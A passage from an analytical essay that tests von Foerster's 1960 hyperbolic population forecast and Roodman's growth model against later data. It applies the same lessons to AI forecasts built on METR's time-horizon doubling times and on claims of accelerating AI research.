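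*Dimensions of global population projections* credits Frank Notestein of Princeton with the first modern world projection of this kind, in 1945. Notestein became the first director of the UN's Population Division, which has published regular projections since the early 1950s. According to endtropy's *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*, the two other leading sources of global projections use the same method. Their results differ because they assume different future births, deaths and migration.

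The UN's record for projecting the world total is good. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared past projections for the year 2000 with the estimate then current, 6.06 billion. The 1958 projection was 3.6% too high, and the worst, from 1968, was 7% too high. Demographers have since raised their estimate for 2000 to about 6.17 billion, which reduces those errors to about 2% and 5%. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most projections since 1968 were within 1% or 2% of later estimates and none was off by more than 5%, but that projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10%.

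Projections for individual countries are much less accurate than those for the world, where overestimates for some countries offset underestimates for others. The National Research Council found that country projections had an average error of less than 5% five years ahead and 17% thirty years ahead. Some of the error comes from the starting figures. For example, demographers cut their estimates of Nigeria's population by almost 30% after its 1991 census.

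Starting figures also explain most of an error that the Overpopulation Project, an advocacy group, has criticized in the UN's projections. The UN's 2024 estimate of the mid-2024 population was 43 million higher than its 2022 edition had projected. The group calls this a 30% error because the UN had expected growth of 144 million over those two years. The world was growing by roughly 70 million a year, close to what the UN expected, so most of the difference must come from a higher estimate of the 2022 population.

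### What each method can know

The age-based method uses information that a population total leaves out. Two countries of 50 million people can have very different futures if one is full of teenagers and the other of pensioners. The National Research Council reported that about half the people alive in 1998 would still be alive in 2050. Most of the women who will have children in the 2040s have already been born, so demographers can count them now. This makes a world peak in 2030 very unlikely without a catastrophe, but Yakovenko's curve can't rule one out because it doesn't use age data.

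The method doesn't explain why birth and death rates change, so demographers have to supply those rates, usually by extending past trends and comparing countries. Their projections for 2000 were too high mainly because fertility in several countries fell faster than they expected. A curve fitted to total population could do better if population size itself affected births and deaths, as von Foerster and his co-authors believed. That was a reasonable hope while growth was accelerating, but the relationship they relied on failed in the early 1970s, and none of the three new formulas identifies one that has replaced it.

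Counting by age helps less in forecasting the late twenty-first century, when most parents will be people not yet born. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the probability that population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier, and projects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than the UN expected then. The UN's date for the peak, in the 2080s, is therefore much less certain than its figures for the next twenty years.

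The forecast of a peak in 2056 rests on a different view of fertility, which researchers can check against new data. 红星新闻 reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a downward trend in fertility in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any of them. If births in Nigeria or India fall faster than the UN assumes, demographers will see the drop in those countries' birth rates years before the world total changes noticeably.

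## Did the slowdown cancel the singularity or postpone it?

Population growth stopped accelerating when couples chose to have fewer children, but total economic output kept growing because income per person kept rising. This renewed interest in the 1960 paper in debates about AI, where the question is whether the fall in births permanently ended the feedback that had sped up growth, or only interrupted it until machines could do what additional people used to do.

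### A loop that ran through people

In a 2019 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the time the world economy took to double had shrunk for thousands of years, but stopped shrinking around 1960. The earlier trend, if continued, would have made the economy infinite early in the twenty-first century. Alexander credited most of the essay's ideas to a conversation with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

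In Alexander's explanation, more people produced more inventions, which in turn supported more people. This loop broke when couples stopped having more children as their incomes rose, so economic growth no longer produced additional inventors. Tractors and factories replaced manual labor but not inventors. AI could restore the loop, because money would buy machines that do research, and income from their discoveries would buy more machines.

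The end of the acceleration is well documented, but the evidence for the long acceleration before it comes from reconstructed figures. The rest of the argument is conjecture, and Alexander called the essay very speculative, especially the part about AI.

The timing is a problem for the claim that slower population growth caused the economic slowdown. World economic growth slowed in the 1970s, but someone born in 1965 would have started work as a researcher around 1990, so falling birth rates could not have reduced the supply of inventors before then. Alexander also notes that a rising share of people became researchers, which should have offset some of the effect of slower population growth.

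The essay makes two historical mistakes that do not affect its main argument. It credits von Foerster with the theory of invention that Taagepera and Kremer developed later, and it says population stopped following the hyperbola in 1961, when growth was still faster than the curve required.

### When would artificial researchers restore the acceleration?

Buying researchers is not enough to produce a singularity. Suppose that technology, A, improves at the rate

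growth rate of A = gR/A^β,

where R is the number of researchers, g is their inventiveness and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Kremer's model has β at zero. With a fixed number of researchers, technology then grows exponentially, and if β is above zero its growth slows down.

If money can buy artificial researchers, then in the simplest case output and the number of researchers both rise in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(1 − β). If β is below 1, growth accelerates towards a singularity. If β is 1, growth is exponential, and if β is above 1, growth slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising. Machines that also replace workers in production would make output rise faster than technology, so growth could accelerate at somewhat higher values of β.

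AI systems now do a growing share of research work, so money can already buy more research labor. It is less certain that the resulting discoveries will raise output enough to pay for still more research. Laboratory experiments, factory construction and regulation could all delay this.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a hyperbolic law with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Roodman then worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. In simplified form, the law is

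growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is world output and s, B and δ are constants. The constant δ allows for gradual decay, such as the loss of knowledge. B corresponds to 1/k in the general hyperbola.

In Roodman's model, a plague reduces output, which lowers the growth rate in later years too, so one shock can delay the whole subsequent history. An ordinary curve fit treats the plague as a temporary departure from a fixed path. The model's mathematics comes from finance, where economists use it to model random price movements. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's less technical account, shows twenty simulated histories that start from the actual output of 10,000 BCE. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one of them and is still finite in 5000 CE in others.

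Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which corresponds to a k of about 1.8. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. With other choices of data, the median falls between 2041 and 2073. For population alone, the median is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson uses the output model to estimate a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Standard extrapolations give annual growth of about 3% or less.

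Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make the singularity avoidable, but the fitted model puts the chance of avoiding it at about 1 in 10^69. That estimate depends on the same law continuing to hold, and the model doesn't account for the possibility that the law is wrong.

### How far growth fell behind

The table compares the growth rate that Roodman's fitted constants give at the start of each period with the average growth of world output in the same data.

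| Period | Rate from the fitted equation (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1970–80 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–90 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2000–10 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 2010–19 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

World output, much like population, at first grew faster than the equation implied and later grew more slowly. For 2019, the equation gives a growth rate of 7.1% a year, but output grew by 2.9%.

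The estimated date has also receded. Roodman's median estimate was 2031 using data up to 2000 and 2047 using data up to 2019, so in 19 years the predicted singularity went from 31 years away to 28. Johansen and Sornette's date similarly kept moving when they added recent population figures. A different set of output estimates, also ending in 2000, gave a median of 2022, which has already passed.

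Roodman reports that the model fails a statistical test of its assumption that each shock is independent of the one before, because its errors come in runs. Growth was faster than the model predicted throughout the nineteenth century and slower in recent decades. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values. In a similar test, actual output was low relative to the simulations at all four dates since 1990.

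### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Roodman does not expect infinite output, but argues that economists should find steady growth more puzzling than acceleration. If an economy produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to four. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation it adds four units of each input instead of one. Every input triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, from four units to 36.

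Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. But actual growth has been steadier than we would expect if output did affect those rates. In the United States, as Roodman acknowledges, income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year on average since 1820, even though the country now has far more people and money to devote to invention.

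Roodman also tested a version of the model in which production uses up natural resources. Output accelerates at first, but resources then run down so fast that output collapses to zero. Roodman concludes that the economy is unstable and could boom or crash, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another boom. The judgement about AI comes from outside the fitted model, whose constants depend only on past output.

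### Was growth accelerating before 1700?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questions whether there was a long hyperbolic trend to resume. Garfinkel examined the sources behind the early estimates and found "very little empirical support" for such a trend. For example, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks the evidence fits a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution at least as well.

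Garfinkel also estimated the power of population size to which the population growth rate was proportional up to 1700. His estimates ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, where zero means exponential growth. This range excludes Kremer's value of roughly 1, although Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor to give the result much weight. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that the power need not be 1, since any positive value leads to a singularity. This is correct, but Garfinkel's range also includes zero and negative values, which do not lead to one.

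Using economic output instead of population adds little evidence for this early period. In Roodman's data, output rose 248-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Population rose 151-fold and output per person only 1.6-fold, so the early output series mostly reflects population growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it uses estimates by the economist Brad De Long, who inferred early incomes from population growth.

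Christiano defended the longer acceleration in the discussion of Garfinkel's post. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold increase. The usual estimates give only about a 40-fold increase, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano accepted that the Roman-era figure could be badly wrong. If population only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase over the earlier period. That is close enough to the estimates that growth may not have accelerated.

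Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, and the early data don't support a much stronger claim. The evidence after 1500 is better. Both sides agree that growth sped up in that period but disagree about whether the acceleration was part of an older pattern.

One change in the pattern of growth would not rule out another. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of exponential phases, each faster than the last. Roodman notes that, by Hanson's extrapolation, output in the next phase would double within days or weeks. This is little more than a guess, because there are so few earlier phases to extrapolate from.

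### A new loop needs its own evidence

A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* does not find the slowdown puzzling. Kremer's law worked until higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children, and the commenter considers such a breakdown the "natural fate" of models of early growth. On this view, the old curve is no basis for predicting future growth.

The objection is right about dates. In Kremer's model, the timing of the singularity depends on how inventive people are and how much food the land yields. With AI, it would depend on the price of computing, the quality of machine research and the time needed to apply discoveries. No fit to past population or output measures any of these, so there is no reason to expect an AI-driven singularity in 2026 or 2047. But the objection does not rule out growth accelerating again, since a new source of researchers could have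 effects that the old data do not reflect.

Roodman answers that giving the hyperbolic model even a little weight should change expectations, because the model makes average future output infinite. But the average is infinite at any probability above zero, so the argument doesn't help us judge how likely an explosion is. Christiano draws a more modest conclusion from history: "maybe, maybe not". That is enough to challenge a confident belief that growth will stay near its recent rate, and he says forecasting what comes next requires looking at the technology itself.

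Recent papers that apply growth history to AI have not supplied that evidence. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues' analogy between population and AI is weak because parents chose to have fewer children, and nothing comparable limits how many copies a company makes of a useful program. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) calculates that growth would reach physical limits about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligent AI, but the calculation assumes that such an AI would make growth explode, which is the point in dispute.

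### Counting androids

*When will androids outnumber humans?* applies Zaccone and Trachenko's population equation to humanoid robots. It assumes about 10,000 of them in 2025 and, based on a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley, a billion in 2050. For the growth between those years, it scales the bank's scenario for the United States up to the world. For the human population, it uses the UN's central projection.

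The model separates factories that people run from a possible later stage in which robots help build robots. In that stage, the number of robots, a, changes at the rate

da/dt = a(r e^(Ka) − δ),

where r is the yearly number of new robots that each existing one helps produce when there are few of them, and δ is the share that wear out each year. If K is positive, each robot becomes more productive as their number rises. Robot numbers sustain their own growth only when r e^(Ka) is greater than δ, which means that each robot must help build more than one successor during its working life.

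| Assumption | When androids equal humans |
|---|---|
| People continue to organise all production | Not by 2100, when there are 4.0 billion androids |
| From 2050 robots add 4% a year, less as numbers rise | About 2100 |
| From 2050 robots add 4% a year | About 2090 |
| From 2050 robots add 4% a year, more as numbers rise | About 2083 |
| From 2035 robots add 20.5% a year, more as numbers rise | 2050 |

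The percentages are net of robots that wear out and are in addition to what ordinary factories produce. *When will androids outnumber humans?* describes the last case as a deliberately extreme stress test. For robots to equal humans in number by 2050 at a constant growth rate, their population would have to rise by 73.5% a year for 25 years.

The paper stresses that these dates are consequences of its assumptions, not forecasts. The fitted curve follows the assumed path for 2025–2050 to within about 3%, but that only shows that the equation can reproduce a bank's scenario. No data exist on how productive robots would be at building other robots. Across 4,096 combinations of the uncertain assumptions, equality by 2100 typically required each robot to help build about two successors. The result depended mainly on how long robots last, when they start building each other and how their productivity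 changes with their numbers, and much less on the number of robots in 2025.

The paper leaves software out of its count, which is its most important omission for Alexander's argument. Robots that assemble other robots add workers, but not necessarily inventors, so billions of androids could exist without restoring accelerating growth. AI could restore that growth long before androids outnumber people, because a program that does research doesn't need a humanoid body.

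## What can a fitted growth curve say about timing?

Forecasters now apply von Foerster's 1960 method to AI by fitting a curve to past growth and reading a date from it. We can use the 66 years of population figures since 1960 to test each step between a close fit and a date.

### Two curves through the same data

The 1960 formula and Kapitza's curve, with his 1996 constants, are each off by about 7% for the 1960 population. For 2020, the formula gives 28.6 billion people and Kapitza's curve gives 8.3 billion.

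Kapitza had seen the slowdown when he chose his constants, but the data available in 1960 could not have ruled out a curve like his. Suppose T1 in his formula is the 1960 paper's singularity date, 2026.87, C is 190 billion and the cut-off time τ is 25 years.

| Year (1 July) | 1960 formula (billions) | Kapitza's formula, τ = 25 years (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| 1800 | 0.835 | 0.836 |
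| 1900 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| 1960 | 2.81 | 2.74 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 5.77 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 10.0 |

The two curves are never more than 3% apart up to 1960, which is less than half the typical scatter of the population estimates. One becomes infinite in 2026, and the other never exceeds 24 billion people.

The 5.5-year margin of error that von Foerster and colleagues gave describes how far the date could move if growth stayed hyperbolic to the end. Adding a cut-off time of 25 years to the curve leaves T1 on the fitted date but removes the infinity, and the margin does not account for that possibility. More estimates of the same quality would have narrowed the margin but hardly helped anyone choose between the curves.

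Even a forecaster who knew the right formula and its constants would still be somewhat uncertain about the date. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) begin with the 1960 forecast and model AI software that improves in separate steps at random times. The waits between steps tend to get shorter. With their illustrative constants, the standard deviation of the singularity's date is about 14% of the expected time remaining if each step raises capability by 10%, and about 37% if each step doubles it. These percentages do not shrink as the singularity approaches, because the next few waits always make up a similar share of the time left.

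The uncertainty is much greater if the forecaster doesn't know how strong the feedback is. Li and colleagues show that if the feedback's strength could be arbitrarily close to the threshold for a singularity, the average wait is infinite, even assuming a singularity will come.

### How far is 4 percent?

Von Foerster and his co-authors defended their forecast by saying they had to extrapolate "only 4 percent" beyond their last observation. They seem to have divided the 69 years from 1958 to 2027 by the 1,958 years before them. This percentage depends on where the calendar begins. The same 69 years would be a 0.6% extrapolation if the count began in 10,000 BC, and a 22% extrapolation if it began in 1650.

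Their law makes growth depend on the number of people, so a better measure of the extrapolation is how far population had to grow beyond the sizes they had observed. On the fitted curve, population rises from 95 million in the year 1 to 2.8 billion in 1960, nearly five doublings. Between 1960 and the singularity, it doubles infinitely many times. By the end of August 2024, more than two years before the singularity, the curve has doubled as many times since 1960 as it did between the year 1 and 1960.

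Von Foerster's equation failed in the early 1970s, when the world's population was still below 4 billion and less than halfway to double its 1960 level.

### The fastest that people can multiply

Von Foerster and his colleagues could have calculated the latest date by which their curve had to fail without forecasting future events. The curve's annual growth rate is 0.99/s, where s is the number of years left before the singularity. If population cannot grow faster than some maximum rate, the curve becomes impossible once s falls below 0.99 divided by that rate. With a maximum of 4% a year, for example, this happens about 25 years before the singularity.

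Natural increase, the excess of births over deaths, has rarely if ever exceeded 4% a year in a whole country. Kenya came close around 1980, with roughly 52 births and 13 deaths a year for every 1,000 people. On the curve, the population of the whole world would be growing at Kenya's 3.9% by the middle of 2001.

The biological limit is higher. The demographer John Bongaarts estimated that women would average about 15 children if they lived with a partner throughout their fertile years and neither breastfed nor used contraception. With modern survival rates, about seven of the 15 would be daughters who reach adulthood. If a generation lasts 30 years, the population would multiply by seven in that time, a growth rate of ln(7)/30, or 6.5% a year.

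| Growth rate | Where it comes from | When the 1960 curve passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05% | World average in 1965–70, the highest for any of the five-year periods since 1960 | 1978 |
| 3.9% | Kenya around 1980 | 2001 |
| 6.5% | Estimated biological maximum | 2011 |
| 10% | No human population | End of 2016 |

A population that grew steadily by 10% a year would consist mostly of children. Only about one person in ten would be a woman aged 15 to 45, and each of them would have to give birth about once a year.

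Demographers knew in the 1950s that the Hutterites were growing by about 4% a year. Taking that as the maximum growth rate, von Foerster and colleagues could have calculated that population would leave their curve by about 2002 at the latest. A limit on the growth rate takes effect much sooner than a limit on numbers. Von Hoerner estimated how many people the Earth could feed, which put the end of growth in 2025, one year before his singularity. Von Foerster's curve gives only about 7.3 billion people in 2001, a billion fewer than are alive now, so its failure by then did not depend on a shortage of food or space.

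The calculation gives only a latest date, and the real break came about 30 years earlier.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes a more general argument based on what he calls the generation time, the time a feedback loop takes to go round once. A curve can become vertical only if its slope, the rise divided by the run, becomes infinite. If each round takes a fixed time, the quantity stays finite at every date, however much it grows in each round. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. The 1960 equation leaves out this delay, so newborn babies speed up growth at once, although they need at least 15 years or so to become parents.

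### Growth rates as an early warning

The world's population growth rate fell below the rate predicted by the curve about 18 years before total population fell below its predicted level. Total population reflects all earlier growth, so Serrin and Umpleby could still find it ahead of schedule after growth had slowed below the predicted rate.

Growth rates are also noisier than population totals. Famine in China lowered the world rate around 1960 and the recovery then raised it, so a forecaster watching single years could have concluded too soon that growth no longer followed the law. The evidence was clearer by 1980, when the rate had been falling for more than a decade. Under the law, it should have risen as the population grew.

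The opposite mistake is to see an acceleration too early. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish accelerating progress from a constant pace. With steps of 10% and a 5% risk of error in each direction, their formula gives about 29. By then, on average, nearly two-thirds of the time before the singularity has passed. They assume the observer knows the starting pace, the size of the possible acceleration and the exact moment of every improvement, which no real forecaster does.

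### A deadline for change

The 1960 curve correctly implied that population growth could not follow the same pattern beyond the 2020s, and growth departed from it before then. An exponential curve has no such end date. Someone who noticed in 1960 that growth had been accelerating for centuries could have learned from the hyperbola that the acceleration had to end within a lifetime. Ord similarly defends singularities in models of AI by comparing them to singularities in physics, which often mark where a model must be replaced by something new.

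The authors deserve only modest credit for this deadline, because any real population would have met it. A population cut by famine in 1965 would have met it, as would one that levelled off in 2020. The curve gave no reason to expect the change in the early 1970s rather than at any other time in those 66 years.

A singularity also doesn't show whether population will depart from the curve by growing faster or slower. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 becomes infinite in 3130, but population began growing faster than that curve more than 1,400 years before that date. With the 1960 curve, population growth slowed instead.

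Ord adds that a hyperbola can be a successful model if it holds over a wide range of sizes, even if growth crosses that range quickly. This could be true of AI, but it was not true of population after 1960, which grew by less than half a doubling before the law failed.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known growth curve in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person.

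METR estimated in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizons at about 27 hours. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the first rate and by a factor of ten at the second.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Similarly, a uniform error in the population estimates would not have changed the date in the 1960 paper. But a bias that grows with task length would change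 the doubling time. For example, METR might have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Refits of the population curve mostly moved the singularity later, whereas new data have so far moved AI forecasts earlier. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the seven-month trend. Seven weeks later, after METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called such forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The measurement's 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original prediction, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

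### Dates from shrinking doubling times

A doubling time that has fallen from seven months to 3.6 invites the reasoning of 1960. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 15% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes d months and each later one is shorter by a fraction f, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

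d + d(1 − f) + d(1 − f)² + ... = d/f.

This is the general hyperbola again, with an exponent k that depends on f. The table starts from a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Exponent k | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None (exponential) | Never |
| 5% | 13.5 | November 2032 |
| 10% | 6.6 | November 2029 |
| 15% | 4.3 | November 2028 |
| 50% | 1 | June 2027 |

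The date depends mainly on f, which the data barely constrain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). One is exponential, one accelerates steadily, one can do either, and one levels off. All four fit almost equally well. When the analysis fitted a curve with a singularity, the data hardly moved its date from the range assumed at the start.

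The same analysis illustrates the weakness of the 1960 error margin. It estimates when the horizon will reach 125 years of human work. With exponential growth, the 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033. With steadily accelerating growth, the average estimate is December 2029, about 18 months before that interval begins. With the levelling curve, the horizon almost never reaches 125 years.

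Forecasts for a nearer target agree better. The three growing curves reach a one-month horizon, on average, between November 2027 and September 2028. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours even earlier, around September 2027. That target is fewer than three doublings away, while the 125-year target is about 13 away, almost as many as METR has recorded since 2019, when the horizon was a few seconds. An exponential curve can therefore give a useful date for a finite target even though the curve has no singularity.

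Some dates from hyperbolic fits have already passed. Hyperbolas fitted to METR's figures up to GPT-5, released in August 2025, put the singularity on 6 November 2025 if k is 1, on 6 May 2026 if k is 2 and on 15 November 2026 if k is 3. The last date is two days after von Foerster's. These hyperbolas seemed to fit better than an exponential only because the comparison measured their errors in hours but fitted the exponential to logarithms. When both are fitted the same way, the exponential fits better.

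METR compared the two curves in 2025, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. The faster growth since then could be a single increase in the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth rising from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold a year, and attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful attempts. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer increase spending on this method faster than on everything else. November's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet. A single drop in the doubling time from seven months to about four gives no reason to expect further drops, just as the faster population growth after 1700 did not by itself imply another acceleration.

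*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes the opposite forecast from the same series, finding that an S-shaped curve fits METR's data more closely than an exponential. The paper concedes that the comparison is not rigorous, because its curve has more constants than METR's. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling. Kapitza's ceilings of 12 to 25 billion people had the same problem. The growth METR found in November is also evidence against an early levelling-off.

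Doubling times could also keep shrinking without ever producing a singularity, as happens when the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size. Ord argues that recent models of AI neglect this possibility. A forecaster who assumes that the growth rate depends only on a power of size, as in the 1960 equation, will interpret any such acceleration as evidence for a singularity at a particular date.

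*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* uses the same method and, like the 1960 title, gives a comically precise date. It fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress, including test scores and the gaps between new models, finds one measure that curves towards a date, and gives that date to the millisecond.

### What would an infinite horizon mean?

Unlike a population, a time horizon could become infinite. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task, and the horizon is the length at which that chance falls to 50%. If a model succeeded more than half the time however long the task was, the curve would never fall to 50% and the horizon would have no finite value. The model would then match or exceed skilled people on tasks of this kind, but its abilities would still be finite.

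Task length is also a less uniform measure than population, where each person counts once. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes and then rises steadily, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent acceleration or slowing in the series could come from this uneven scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, which makes it hard to say what exponential improvement in ability would mean.

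METR's tasks may also be poor guides to other work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for the same models on real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Both comparisons use a success rate of 80%.

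A constant gap would delay any target by a fixed number of doublings without changing the doubling time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months each. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. Four months is a short record, though, and some of the company's tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would hold down success rates however good the models became.

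### Is there a maximum growth rate for AI?

Researchers can measure the feedback in AI more directly than von Foerster and his colleagues could measure their "coalitions". In early November METR reported on progress at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (interval 1.3 to three times), and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away, but warns that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. This is stronger evidence of a feedback loop than anything in the 1960 paper, but the extrapolated date still depends on how the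 speed-up continues, which a doubling of pace at one company cannot establish.

Nobody has found a firm maximum growth rate for AI comparable to the biological limit on births, but computing power may limit it to some extent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of the computing power used by AI developers. On that assumption, halving the growth rate of computing power would lengthen a horizon doubling time of 3.6 months to 7.2 months. The paper projects that OpenAI's computing power will keep growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. But better algorithms could weaken the link between computing power and the horizon, so this limit is much less certain than the time it takes a child to grow up.

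Generation time matters here too. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it for further research prevents a singularity in their model, although growth can still be faster than exponential. Humans cannot shorten childhood, but developers can shorten this delay by training and releasing models more often. To reach a singularity, they would have to keep shortening it. On the path where each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, the horizon is doubling in under a month by about May 2028. In the last three months before the singularity, it doubles in less than two weeks, and METR says a single evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.
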